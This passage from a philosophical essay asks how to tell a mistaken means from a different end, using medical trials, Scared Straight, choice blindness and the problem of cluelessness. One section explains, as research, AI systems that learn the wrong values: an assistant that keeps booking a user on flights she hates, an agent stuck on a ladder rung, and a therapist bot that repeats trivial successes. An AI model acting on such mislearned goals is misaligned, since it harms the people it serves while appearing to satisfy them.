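Philosophers disagree about why doctors held that belief, and *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* (Leefmann, 2021) describes two accounts. Jeremy Howick thinks the case shows the danger of reasoning from a partly understood mechanism, and the need for randomised trials. Bennett Holman replies that many experts had doubts from the start. Even Bernard Lown, a leading supporter of the idea that extra beats lead to sudden death, had warned that only a minority of patients needed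 treatment for them. Holman reports that the drug companies and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) organised a conference to decide whether companies had to show that their drugs prevented deaths or only that they suppressed extra beats. Most speakers favoured the second, cheaper test, the chairman headed off critical discussion, and the FDA accepted the result. The companies then promoted the drugs to doctors, partly by publishing the same study several times.

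Leefmann accepts Holman's history only for the sake of argument. If it is accurate, it adds to Howick's account without refuting it. The reasoning from mechanism was weak, and people with money at stake helped make it look strong. If accurate, the history also supports Yudkowsky's point about organisations, since the companies needed approval and suppressing extra heartbeats was enough to get it.

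Doctors may since have made the opposite mistake. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a review of the drug's use today, accepts that CAST justified a warning for patients who have had heart attacks and whose hearts pump weakly. But it criticises the later habit of applying the result to people with quite different heart conditions, whom CAST never studied. A check on a means covers only the people and circumstances studied, and applying the result more widely relies on another causal belief, which can also be false.

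### Cancer drugs approved on surrogate measures

Regulators still rely on surrogates, often for good reason. It can take years to learn whether a cancer drug lengthens lives, and dying patients can't wait. Under accelerated approval, the FDA therefore lets companies sell a drug on evidence such as shrinking tumours, but requires them to run further trials to confirm that patients benefit.

Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, followed 46 accelerated approvals that the FDA granted between 2013 and 2017, each for one drug against one cancer. After more than five years, confirmatory trials had shown for 20 of the 46 that patients lived longer or had a better quality of life. The FDA had nevertheless converted 29 of the 46 to regular approval, in many cases because it accepted another surrogate, such as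 a longer time before the tumour grew.

Some of the other 26 drugs may still help patients, unlike encainide. Their trials either had not finished or had measured only another surrogate, so nobody has shown that they do. After five years, more than half of these approvals either had not been checked against the end or had failed the check, and patients were taking the drugs in the meantime.

### Scared Straight

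In the 1970s, prisoners serving life sentences in New Jersey began a programme to frighten teenagers away from crime. Inmates shouted at the visiting teenagers and told them exaggerated stories of rape and murder. A 1979 television film reported that 16 of 17 young offenders had stayed out of trouble for three months after the visit. More than 30 other places in the United States copied the programme, known as Scared Straight. It cost very little and fitted what many people already believed about deterring crime.

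The programme was close to excellent by the success ratios of van Berkel and colleagues. But the film gave no figures for similar teenagers who had not taken part. *Scared Straight and Other Juvenile Awareness Programs for Preventing Juvenile Delinquency* (Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and colleagues, 2013) reviewed nine trials of prison visits with 946 participants in total. All but one of the trials were described as assigning participants at random. The table gives the results of the six trials for which the review reports the share of each group that got into trouble again.

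| Trial | Participants | Offended again after a visit | Offended again with no visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 1967 | 60 | 43% | 17% |
| Illinois, 1979 | 161 | 17% | 12% |
| Virginia, 1981 | 80 | 41% | 39% |
| Texas, 1981 (visit without counselling) | 160, in four groups | 36% | 28% |
| New Jersey, 1982 | 82 | 41% | 11% |
| California, 1983 | 108 | 81% | 67% |

In every row, the teenagers who visited a prison did worse than those who didn't. In New Jersey, where the programme began, 89 per cent of the teenagers who didn't visit stayed out of trouble for six months, so the film's figure of 94 per cent over three months was weak evidence that the visits worked.

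Most of these trials were too small to prove much separately, and only the Michigan and New Jersey differences were clearly larger than chance would produce. Petrosino and colleagues therefore pooled the six with a seventh, which had found hardly any difference. They calculated that a visit multiplied the odds of a new offence by 1.68 (confidence interval 1.20 to 2.36). If 30 per cent of teenagers would offend again without a visit, about 42 per cent would do so after one. The New Jersey trial was seriously flawed because three of the eleven agencies that referred teenagers had not assigned them properly. Without that trial, the odds multiplier falls to 1.47, which still points to harm.

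Nobody knows why the visits would increase crime. The reviewers at first suspected that the harshest presentations backfired, but the Michigan programme, a tour with no presentation, had one of the worst results. Arnold Shapiro, who produced the original film, objects that the trials are old and that the programme has changed. The reviewers answer that the results did not improve from one trial to the next, but the trials they compared ended in 1983, so this is weak evidence about a programme that changed afterwards. They make a stronger case that anyone who runs a new version should have to test it.

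A later analysis, *Effects of Awareness Programs on Juvenile Delinquency* (van der Put, Boekhout van Solinge and colleagues, 2021), combined 13 studies with 1,536 participants and found no significant effect overall, good or bad. It was broader than the earlier analysis, including programmes in which former prisoners visit schools, studies without random assignment, and offences that the teenagers reported themselves. It also counted outcomes other than crime, such as attitudes and dropping out of school, so its average does not measure the same thing as the earlier one. The results make it less certain that such programmes do harm, but they don't support the film's claim that the visits prevent crime.

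van der Put and colleagues did find that the programmes improved antisocial attitudes, by nearly half a standard deviation. This may explain why people who ran them thought that they worked. In the California trial, the teenagers who had visited the prison came out better on all eight measures of attitude, and the police arrested more of them. In Illinois, the participants, parents and teachers who answered a survey all supported the programme, although the visitors had slightly more contact with the police than the others. Attitudes were a proxy for behaviour, and an easy one to observe on the day of the visit.

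When the bad results came out in California, officials ended the evaluation and kept the programme. Perhaps they didn't believe the results, or perhaps they wanted more from the programme than crime prevention.

### Predicting one's own feelings

People choose jobs, homes and holidays partly by imagining how they will feel afterwards. The psychologists Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson call these predictions affective forecasts. Each forecast is a belief about what a choice will cause, so anyone can check it by comparing the predicted feeling with the actual one.

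Gilbert and Wilson's best-known study, *Immune Neglect* (1998, with three colleagues), asked assistant professors how happy they would be in the years after their university decided whether to give them tenure, a permanent post. The professors expected that getting tenure would make them much happier for the first few years. The study also asked people who had already been through the decision how happy they were, and those who had been turned down were not reliably less happy than those who had succeeded. Gilbert and Wilson think that people overlook how good they are at coming to terms with bad news. They call the general tendency to overestimate the emotional effect of events the impact bias.

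The people who made the predictions in this study were not the people who reported their feelings, which weakens the comparison. In *Accuracy and Artifact* (2012), Levine, Lench and colleagues made the more general criticism that researchers typically ask people how they will feel if some event happens, and later ask how they feel in general, without mentioning the event. Someone who hears the first question is likely to predict how she will feel *about the event*, but when she hears the second, she may be thinking about something else. Levine and colleagues therefore asked people about their feelings in general and about their feelings about a specific event, either an election or an exam grade. The participants predicted their feelings about the event quite accurately. They overestimated only their feelings in general, and did so less when the researchers made the meaning of the question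 clear.

Wilson and Gilbert replied in *The Impact Bias Is Alive and Well* (2013) that their critics' survey of the research had left out studies that contradict them and misclassified others. The dispute matters less to someone making a decision than to psychologists. Suppose Levine and colleagues are right, and an assistant professor correctly predicts how bitter she will feel whenever she thinks about being refused tenure. She will still misjudge how happy her life will be if she judges it by that bitterness, since she will spend most of her time thinking about other things. If she wants a happy life, she needs to know how she will feel in general, and people seem to predict that wrongly.

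### Why there is no general rate of error

These cases show that experts can be wrong for years about a means that thousands of people use, and that everyone involved can miss the mistake. The heart doctors saw steadier heartbeats, and the prison staff saw chastened teenagers. In both cases, a comparison with people who had not had the treatment revealed the mistake. The cases don't show that people are usually wrong about their means.

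But researchers don't choose what to test at random. They run expensive trials where they have doubts and where a mistake would do a lot of harm, and surprising results become famous. The figure of 20 out of 46 for the cancer drugs covers only drugs that the FDA had approved early, on incomplete evidence, so it can't be generalized to a drug like aspirin or to career choices.

It is hard to say how often means achieve their ends, because it isn't clear what counts as one means. A man who drives to the shop for chocolate relies on beliefs about his keys, the brakes, the road and the opening hours, and nearly all of them are true. We could count his trip as one successful means or as dozens. Published trials leave out most of the means that work, because nobody runs a randomised trial to find out whether a key opens a front door. To get a rate, we have to ask a narrower question, such as how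 often drugs that shrink a certain kind of tumour also lengthen lives, and the answer will be a good guide only to similar drugs.

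## Telling a mistaken means from a different end

If the California officials who kept the prison visits going wanted less crime, they were relying on a means that had failed when tested. But they may have wanted to punish young offenders, or to show voters that they were tough on crime, and the visits may have done both very well. The researchers had counted arrests, which was the right test only if the officials wanted less crime.

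We can therefore check a means only if we know the end. In the trial of heart drugs, it was safe to assume that the patients wanted to live. Often, though, the end is uncertain, because someone who chooses A over B may want A, or may want B and be planning badly.

### Many ends fit the same behaviour

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) illustrates the problem with a game of poker. Alice has a very strong hand, and Bob can beat it only if he holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice could fold, but she calls, which means she matches his bet and the better hand wins the money.

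Perhaps Alice wants money, and called because the odds are that Bob's hand is weaker. Or perhaps she wants Bob, hopes to flatter him by letting him win a large sum, and called because his confidence convinced her that he had the tens. She needs to win this hand for the first end and lose it for the second, but a sensible player could make the same call for either.

Armstrong and Mindermann accept that if Alice is human, watching her for longer, especially when she knows what Bob is holding, would usually show whether she is making a mistake or wants something else. But they think this works because we already assume a great deal about people, for instance that Alice wants much the same thing from one hand to the next and plays to get it. They argue that without such assumptions, no amount of watching would be enough.

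They describe a person by two things. A *reward function* gives a number for how much she wants each thing she might do in each situation, much like the utility function in Yudkowsky's model. A *planner* turns a reward function into behaviour. It may be perfectly rational, or it may contain any mixture of bias, forgetfulness and confusion. We see only the behaviour that the two produce together:

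planner(reward) = behaviour

Even if we knew what Alice would do in every possible situation, we would still have one equation with two unknowns, her reward function and the planner that turns it into behaviour. Any reward function is consistent with what she does, because we can always pair it with a planner that ignores it and produces her behaviour.

Some of the pairs that fit are absurd, and they fit everyone:

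- Alice wants nothing, and behaves as she does for no purpose.
- At every moment Alice wants to do exactly what she is doing, and she is perfectly rational.
- At every moment Alice wants to do anything but what she is doing, and she is perfectly irrational, so she always picks the action she wants least.

Someone who wants to *help* Alice has to know whether to hope that Bob has the tens, because the pairs predict the same behaviour but imply opposite kinds of help. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* contrasts this with physics, where it makes no practical difference which of two theories is true if they make all the same predictions, since we can use either. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever a helper does, there is some reward function consistent with everything Alice does under which the helper loses at least half as much as it could have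 lost by doing the worst possible thing.

### Why the simplest account does not help

Choosing the simplest theory that fits the evidence, as scientists usually do, would not rule out absurd explanations of Alice's behaviour, such as "Alice wants the opposite of everything she does". Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would write out the planner and the reward function. By this measure the absurd pairs are among the simplest that fit, even though "Alice likes money" sounds much simpler. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to generate Alice's behaviour, and the absurd pairs contain little more than that.

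Simplicity also fails to separate the true account of what Alice wants and how she plans from a version with a minus sign in front of each part. In that version, she wants the opposite of what she really wants, and her planner aims at the opposite of whatever she wants. The two minus signs cancel, so her behaviour is the same, and the program describing this version is only slightly longer.

The true account, they argue, is longer than the absurd ones because it has to specify Alice's mistakes and how large they are. In one experiment, having people think about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A full account of Alice would have to include the size of this effect on her and explain why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Her behaviour alone doesn't separate what she wants from what she gets wrong, so the account has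 to add that distinction.

The paper proves its claims about the absurd pairs and the mirror image. The proofs assume a reasonable programming language, since somebody could rig a language so that the true account was a single character long. The claim that the true account is more complicated is a conjecture, supported by informal arguments such as that nobody has yet found a simple recipe for it. But the main conclusion doesn't depend on the conjecture. Even if the true account were as simple as any other, its mirror image would be about equally simple, and we still couldn't tell a person's ends from their opposites.

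Economists often avoid the problem by assuming that people choose what they prefer. This fixes the planner, so preferences can be inferred from behaviour. The assumption is a useful approximation, but it rules out the possibility of a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann object that people who fail to reach a goal they could have reached didn't necessarily want to fail. Korsgaard made the same objection about the man who leaves his medicine on the shelf.

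Another suggestion is to examine Alice's brain. If we found that she estimated her chance of winning from the cards, and called because it was above one half, we would conclude that she wanted the money. If she estimated it from Bob's manner, and called because it was *below* one half, we would conclude that she wanted Bob. This could help, but we would first need a way to identify which activity in her brain was an estimate of her chance of winning.

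### The principle of charity

People nevertheless work out what others want all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share what they call "normative assumptions" about what humans are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. Philosophers had discussed similar assumptions for decades as the principle of charity.

The American philosopher Donald Davidson gave the example of a friend who sees a ketch sail past and admires the handsome "yawl", which is another kind of two-masted sailing boat. The friend may have mistaken the ketch for a yawl, or he may have seen it correctly and use the word "yawl" differently. What he says depends on both what he believes and what he means by his words, just as what Alice does depends on both what she believes and what she wants. Davidson's solution was to interpret people as mostly consistent, mostly right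 about the world and mostly in favour of what is good, all by our own standards. He thought we had no alternative, because if we took someone to be wrong about nearly everything, we would have no grounds for thinking we had understood him.

In a 1974 paper, David Lewis imagined that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl and have to work out what he believes, wants and means. Lewis required that Karl's beliefs and wants make sense of what he does, and that they be the ones he ought to have, which in practice means roughly those we would have had with his upbringing and evidence. Lewis later added that, to be charitable, we should favour natural wants over contrived ones. We should take Karl to want a long life, rather than to want a long life unless he was born on a Monday and, if he was, a life lasting an even number of weeks.

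Charity rules out the absurd pairs, since nobody thinks that in Alice's place they would have wanted the opposite of everything they did. It also leads us to sensible conclusions in ordinary cases. When a man gives penicillin to a sister who is allergic to it, we suppose he wants her to live and doesn't know about the allergy.

The principle of charity assumes that other people want roughly what we would want, so it leans towards finding mistaken means where there may be different ends. It is a good rule because people with very different ends are rare, but it works badly when we meet one. Suppose we watched Parfit's man, who does not care about pain on future Tuesdays, book one painful operation after another for a Tuesday. A charitable observer would guess that he had heard the surgeon was better on Tuesdays, and would keep looking for a false belief long after they should have concluded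 that he did not care about the pain.

Our standards also differ. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a comparison of Americans and Indians, who gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. They also cite an experiment by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known choice problem, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Two charitable observers may therefore disagree about whether someone has made a mistake, and they can't settle it by pointing to the person's behaviour.

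### Asking people what they wanted

If we ask Alice why she did what she did, she may have reasons to lie, and even an honest answer could be wrong.

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces each and asked them to point to the face they found more attractive in each pair. After some of the choices, the experimenter handed them the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it. In three of the fifteen cases, he used a card trick to hand them the one they had rejected.

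The experimenters made 354 of these swaps, and people noticed only 46 of them at the time, or 13 per cent. The figure rises to 26 per cent at most if it includes people who said in an interview afterwards that they had noticed something. Participants had two seconds, five seconds or as long as they liked to choose. Those with unlimited time did better, but even when the faces looked quite different, they noticed no more than 27 per cent of the swaps at the time. Johansson and colleagues call this failure to notice "choice blindness".

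When people failed to notice the swap, they usually went on to explain a choice they had not made. Independent raters, who did not know which explanations followed a swap, found these explanations just as confident, detailed and emotional as the others. Some people mentioned features that only the substituted face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde. Others described the face they had originally chosen, for instance by praising the smile of a woman who looked solemn.

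Johansson told the British Psychological Society's research digest that the interviews afterwards had ruled out the possibility that people noticed the swap but were too embarrassed to say so. But *Restoring sight in choice blindness* reports evidence of covert detection from people's pupils and behaviour, so people who don't mention a swap may sometimes have registered it at some level. The same paper lists later experiments with tastes, smells and sounds, and others that reportedly shifted people's political attitudes or got them to reverse a moral attitude moments after stating it.

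The original experiment doesn't show that people have no real preferences. Participants chose between strangers' faces with nothing at stake, and many may have had only a slight preference. The experiment also doesn't show that people invent their reasons for choices they *did* make. Johansson and colleagues mention that a radical reader might suspect this, but they draw no conclusion about what causes the effect.

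A later study suggests that people who miss a change to their stated preference keep more of the original than they seem to. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014), in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, asked 88 people to rate how sympathetic they found twenty faces on a ten-point scale. The researchers then altered three of the ratings by three points, showed people some of their ratings, including the altered ones, and asked for reasons. People missed about 41 per cent of the changes. But when the researchers told them that some ratings had been altered and asked them to recall their own, they gave the altered figure in only 3 per cent of cases.

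These experiments are a reason not to take a confident explanation as proof of someone's end. The violinist says that quartet playing is what she admired all along. She may be right, but she might say so just as sincerely if she had talked herself into it last month. Her word is stronger evidence if it fits what she did before she had anything to explain, such as which concerts she went to as a student.

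### Arguments about means and arguments about ends

The same uncertainty affects arguments between people. In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, Yudkowsky contrasts an argument over banning guns, in which both sides may want less crime and disagree only about how to get it, with one over female circumcision. He thinks the two sides in the circumcision argument want different things, and aren't really disagreeing about the best way to treat women fairly or make them happy.

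He says that two people who miss the distinction can share an end, disagree about the facts, and each decide that the other must be a sociopath. Few people on either side of the gun debate are likely to want more people to die. Someone who makes the opposite mistake, and assumes that everybody shares her ends, may keep citing statistics to an opponent who has different ends.

Neither example is clear-cut. A gun owner may also care about freedom. A mother who has her daughter circumcised may want above all for the girl to be happy, and believe that no man in their village would marry her otherwise. If she is right, she and her critics could share an end and agree about the village as it is now, and disagree only about whether it could change. Other defenders of the practice may value it as a religious duty, whatever it does to the girl. A single public argument can contain both kinds of dispute,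 so it makes more sense to ask what a particular person wants than what the argument is about.

In the formal model, an instrumental value depends on a belief, so we can test for one by asking whether the person would still hold the value if the belief changed. Yudkowsky recommends questions of the form "Would you do X if Y?" For example, would you still want to ban guns if you learned that a ban would lead to more deaths? Someone who says no wanted the ban at least mainly as a means of saving lives, while someone who says yes has some other reason, which we can ask about next.

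These questions are useful but easy to answer badly. A person may refuse to imagine that she is wrong about guns, or may suspect a trap. She also has a motive to present a means as an end, because nobody can refute an end with statistics. Yudkowsky warns that misleading dilemmas can confuse people. A person's behavior after her belief really changes is better evidence. For example, Yudkowsky's shopper took the keys out of his pocket when he heard about the earthquake.

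Even this test can mislead, since a value can remain after the belief that gave rise to it is gone. *Value Differences As Differently Crystallized Metaphysical Heuristics* (2018) describes how this could happen with punishment. Anger at wrongdoers helps a society deter people from harming one another, and so does the idea that a crime upsets the balance of the universe until someone avenges it. A person who takes this idea seriously may come to believe that wrongdoers must suffer whether or not their suffering prevents future crimes.

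Someone who once supported prisons as a deterrent may come to want punishment for its own sake. He would still want prisons if we proved that they don't deter anyone, so he isn't mistaken about a means. Yet he might not have come to want punishment if it had never deterred anyone. This history explains his value but doesn't show whether it is right or wrong. If someone who supports prisons only as a deterrent pointed the history out to him, he might change his mind, or he might reply that he now sees what justice requires.

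### What happens when a means is taken for an end

Mistaking someone's means for her end can do serious harm, even though the means usually leads to the end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows this for computer programs that learn what people want from their choices. A program may infer from a woman's choice of vegetables over ice cream that she likes vegetables. If she dislikes them and eats them for her health, the program would do better to find her a healthier ice cream.

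Their central example has three states: a common state where nothing much happens, an unpleasant stage, and a goal that one can reach only through the unpleasant stage. To put it in human terms, imagine a woman who hates flying but flies to see her grandchildren. An ordinary day is worth 0 to her, a day of flying –1, and a day with the grandchildren 100. After each visit she is back at home, where she waits on average 100 days for the next chance to fly. If she takes every chance, each round lasts about 102 days:

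true average = (–1 + 100) / 102 = 0.97 a day

Now suppose that an assistant has seen her board the plane at every opportunity, and concludes that she rather likes flying. It values a day in the air at 5 and has everything else right. It compares two plans:

visit the grandchildren whenever possible: (5 + 100) / 102 = 1.03 a day

fly every day: 5 a day

The assistant books her on one flight after another, and she never arrives. Her true average is then –1 a day, the lowest possible in the example. The assistant correctly gave seeing her grandchildren twenty times the value it mistakenly gave flying, but this did not help her, because she can see them only occasionally and can fly every day.

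Marklund and colleagues prove that in their example even a slight confusion of this kind leads to the worst result, if the goal is valuable enough and hard enough to return to. They also show how a common method of learning from choices would produce the confusion. In this method, people choose between two short stretches of behaviour, and the program learns from their choices on the assumption that they judge only what happens within each one. If people also consider where each stretch is leading, the program will treat a promising position as something they want for its own sake.

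The theorem covers only the three-state example, but there is some evidence from real programs. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. Researchers trained a program on a reward function learned from people, and the program climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an automated therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. Patients begin by resisting a compulsion for a minute or so, and the therapist learns to value these short successes. It keeps producing them and never moves on to the longer periods of resistance that would cure the patient. A company would probably notice and correct this, but it might then find that the therapist had come to value some other step.

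Mill's miser came to want money for itself, so he at least gets what he now wants by accumulating it. The woman on the plane has the same ends as before, but someone else has got them wrong.

### Inferring ends from other ends

In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, the philosopher de Font-Reaulx (2025) proposes distinguishing means from ends by learning how a person's values depend on one another. He points out that we can predict what strangers want in situations they have never faced. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin would rather not have a scorpion in his bedroom tonight. Without having watched the cousin avoid scorpions, he can infer this from other things that almost everyone wants, such as staying healthy.

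The inference can run in both directions. If we know that Miriam wants to avoid the flu and believes that a vaccine would help, we can predict that she will want the vaccine. If we see her get vaccinated, we can infer that she wants to avoid the flu. An ordinary utility function would record that she values both things, and how much, but not that she values one *because* of the other. De Font-Reaulx therefore divides the value of an outcome into two parts:

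V(outcome) = intrinsic value + the difference it makes to other outcomes she values

He uses "intrinsic value" to mean how much Miriam wants an outcome for its own sake. Suppose catching the flu is worth –50 to her and staying well is worth 0. She believes her chance of catching it is 10 per cent without the vaccine and 4 per cent with it, so the vaccine changes her expected result from –5 to –2, a gain of 3. If she dislikes needles and the injection itself is worth –1 to her, the vaccine is worth 2 overall and she gets it. If she came to believe the vaccine didn't work, only the –1 would be left and she wouldn't get it. A program that had recorded only that Miriam likes vaccines would wrongly predict that she would still get vaccinated.

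De Font-Reaulx also discusses Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. Ben may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label. If we already know that he hates anchovies, we have good evidence that he made a mistake. This is probably how people usually tell a mistaken means from a different end. They ask which explanation fits the rest of what they know about the person, rather than judging one choice alone.

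Armstrong and Mindermann's result still applies to the proposal, because we had to learn somehow that Ben hates anchovies. Perhaps he pushed them to the side of his plate, but a man who loved anchovies would do the same if his planner were strange enough. De Font-Reaulx assumes that people mostly pursue what they want in a sensible way given their beliefs, and that assumption serves the same purpose as charity. He cites a good deal of neuroscience to support it, though the experiments must also rest on some assumptions about what their subjects find rewarding. He has not tested the method on real people's choices.

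He also leaves open what a helper should do once it has found a mistake. His example is a person who smokes only because he falsely believes that it will hardly affect his health. Williams would say that the smoker has no reason to smoke, just as the man with the petrol had no reason to drink it. It doesn't follow that someone else should take away his cigarettes, particularly if he might value making his own decisions more than his health.

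### Whether anyone has terminal values in the strict sense

All these methods look for an end behind the means, but Richard Ngo, who writes about artificial intelligence, doubts that agents have terminal values in a strict sense. He compares values with genes. The genes for chlorophyll have no special status in evolution, but they evolved early and many other genes came to depend on them, so it would now be very hard to replace them without breaking everything else. One could still call them "terminal" and say that a plant's other genes exist to pass them on. This would give good predictions, since later genes do tend to help the chlorophyll genes survive.

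Ngo thinks that human values develop in much the same way. A child starts with a few simple wants and finds ways to satisfy them. Some of these ways become wants themselves, which lead to further ones. We could then describe which of a person's goals have power over which others, and which would be easiest to replace, without sorting them into two kinds. To resolve conflicts between goals, he suggests looking for compromise goals that keep what matters most in each, much as the violinist did when she joined a quartet.

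This fits the story about punishment, and it explains why people find it hard to say where their chains of reasons end. But means don't always become ends. Many people work for forty years at jobs they never come to love, and retire as soon as they can afford to. Other people love something the first time they try it, as Michelle loved reviving the tree. Someone can also agree with Ngo about how values grow and regret that they grow this way. The people running a charity founded to feed the hungry may come to care mainly about its size, and its founders would have good reason to prevent this if they could.

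Even if Ngo is right, some wants depend on beliefs more than others do. A man who eats spinach only because he thinks it is healthy will stop if he learns that it isn't, but he will still like the taste of chocolate after learning that it is bad for him. Checking a means requires only that difference. We can hold one of a person's goals fixed during the test, without claiming that it will never change, and ask whether her actions achieve it. For example, a trial can still show that the prison visits failed to reduce crime.

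However, we could no longer tell from a failed check alone what has to change. Suppose the California officials began the visits to reduce crime but, after years of watching teenagers come out shaken and polite, had partly come to value the visits themselves. When the arrest figures showed that the visits weren't reducing crime, the officials could have dropped them as a failed means or kept them as something they now wanted anyway. On Ngo's view, there may have been no fact about which choice fitted their real end until they decided.

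## Ends whose achievement cannot be observed

A person can know exactly what she wants and never find out whether she got it. If she wants salvation, for example, no one keeps records of who has been saved, whereas researchers could test the prison visits using police records of arrests.

A man who gives to the poor to save his soul is using giving as a means to salvation. His belief that giving leads to salvation could be false, but nobody alive can compare the souls of people who gave with those of people who didn't. He can still check whether his plan fits his other beliefs. If his scripture teaches that God rewards only secret gifts, he should stop putting his name on them. This would make him more consistent, but a follower of a false religion could be just as consistent.

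Other people's welfare is easier to judge. Suppose a woman wants her mother, who has dementia and no longer speaks, to be content. She can't observe contentment, but she can see whether her mother eats, sleeps and smiles at music. These signs are proxies and may not match how her mother feels. If her mother becomes quieter on a new drug but also stops smiling, the drug may only be sedating her. Patients who can still speak can say how they felt when they showed the same signs, so the daughter has some evidence about what the signs mean. She can keep improving her guess, though she can never compare it directly with what her mother feels.

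Someone who wants the world to go as well as possible over the long run has a different difficulty. People in later centuries will see many effects of his actions, but they will not be able to trace them to him or know what would have happened if he had acted otherwise.

### How small acts change who is born

In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves traces the effects of helping an old lady across the road. Suppose a man stops on his way home to do this. He and the lady are then in slightly different places for the rest of the day, and they delay other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and the delay almost certainly means that a different sperm fertilises the egg, so a different child is born. Everything that child and its descendants do follows partly from the man's decision to stop, and most of it matters far more than one safe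 crossing.

In a paper of 2000, James Lenman used effects like these against consequentialism, which he takes to be the view that the right act is the one with the best actual consequences. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* (2009) set out his argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. Many acts, including trivial ones, affect who is later born, and so have enormous effects that nobody can trace.
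2. The effects we can foresee are therefore a tiny part of the total.
3. So if consequentialism is true, we can hardly ever tell whether such an act is right. We could not even tell whether Hitler acted wrongly in starting the Holocaust, which changed who was born on a vast scale.
4. But we can tell that he acted wrongly.
5. So consequentialism is false.

The first two steps matter to anyone who cares about results, whatever they think makes an act right. A woman who cares only about her own family still cannot foresee how her choices will affect her descendants, or anyone else, in 300 years.

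Greaves argues that the effects of an act are unlikely to die away, because the number of people whose existence depends on it is likely to grow with each generation. The good and bad effects are also unlikely to cancel out completely, even if they are random. If you toss a coin 10,000 times, stepping forward for heads and back for tails, you will finish on average about 80 steps from where you started. Similarly, if the act had 10,000 unforeseen effects, each as important as the crossing and equally likely to be good or bad, their combined effect would on average be about 80 times as important as the crossing.

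### When unknown effects cancel in expectation

Greaves accepts that we can't know which act will in fact turn out better. But an agent choosing what to do needs expected utilities, and she argues that the unknown effects cancel there. Suppose the safe crossing is worth 1, and a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century would be worth –1 billion. Helping the old lady might lead to the dictator's birth, but for every story in which it does, there is an equally plausible story in which walking past her does. The man should therefore give both the same probability, say one in a million:

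EU(help) = 1 + (0.000001 × –1,000,000,000) = –999

EU(walk on) = 0 + (0.000001 × –1,000,000,000) = –1,000

Helping is better by 1, which is the value of the crossing. The result would be the same for any other probability, as long as he used it for both acts. Cluelessness is having no basis for judging whether an action's total consequences are better or worse than the alternative's. Greaves calls this case "simple" cluelessness and thinks it harmless. *The Cluelessness Objection*, a chapter on the website utilitarianism.net, gives the example of a doctor who saves a pregnant woman who is an ancestor of Hitler. The doctor made a reasonable choice that had a terrible result, like someone who gives his sister the right drug and sees her die.

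Lenman objects that this reasoning relies on the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give two possibilities equal probability if we have no more reason to believe one than the other. The rule can give contradictory probabilities. If I am about to take a book from my shelf and all you know about the covers is that each has one colour, you might say that the book is either red or not red, and give red a probability of one half. But you might also list ten colours and give red one tenth.

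Greaves agrees that the unrestricted rule is false, but says that some narrower version must be true. If all you know about a coin is that it has two sides, one half is the only sensible probability for heads. She adds that the standard analysis of medical trials makes a similar assumption, so someone who rejected all such reasoning would have no grounds for taking a doctor's advice. Such reasoning seems right in the dictator case, because the two sets of stories match one for one and nobody has to choose between rival ways of dividing up the possibilities.

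*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction between simple cases and harder ones fails. Admittedly, the possible effects of a real act don't always mirror each other. A man who stops in traffic, for instance, may set a good example to onlookers but may also cause an accident.

### When there are reasons on both sides

Greaves is more worried by what she calls "complex" cluelessness, where we have some reason to think one act will tend to have much better long-run effects, some reason to think the other will, and no agreed way to weigh these reasons. Her main example is the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that gives out insecticide-treated bednets. Charity evaluators rank it highly because it prevents deaths among children under five. But a child who survives may live another sixty years and have children, and lower child mortality also affects how many children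 other parents have. A larger population could be good or bad, and the principle of indifference is no help because the arguments that the world has too many people are not symmetrical with the arguments that it has too few. Foreign-funded clinics might also weaken the pressure on governments to provide health care.

*Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) puts invented numbers on a similar case. A donor can pay for bednets or for a treat for a critically ill child. Saving a child from malaria is worth 10 and the treat is worth 1. The future is worth –100 if people use up the world's resources and 50 if they don't. The probability that they use them up is 0.3 if the donor pays for the treat. If he pays for bednets, that probability could be anything from 0.3 to 0.8, because the population may grow.

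EU(treat) = 1 + (0.3 × –100) + (0.7 × 50) = 6

EU(nets), if the probability is 0.3 = 10 + (0.3 × –100) + (0.7 × 50) = 15

EU(nets), if the probability is 0.8 = 10 + (0.8 × –100) + (0.2 × 50) = –60

The two gifts are equally good if nets raise the probability to 0.36, so a small change in a figure that nobody knows reverses the answer. (In this example nets can only make things worse for the future. A fuller version would include the possibility that a larger population invents ways to save resources, which would make the range wider.)

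The donor could simply settle on his best guess. Greaves allows that this may be the correct response. But another donor with the same evidence could guess differently and reach the opposite conclusion, and *Should you go with your best guess?* (2025) argues against the view that rationality demands such precise estimates. Kollin and colleagues represent the donor's uncertainty by the whole range of probabilities that his evidence allows. One gift is then better than the other only if it is at least as good on every probability in the range and better on at least one. Neither gift passes this test, so on a common rule, called maximality, the donor may choose either. In *Maximal Cluelessness*, Andreas Mogensen argues that this rule and the importance of unknown long-run effects are together in tension with many of the priorities that effective altruists recommend. (Effective altruists try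 to do as much good as they can with the money and time they give.)

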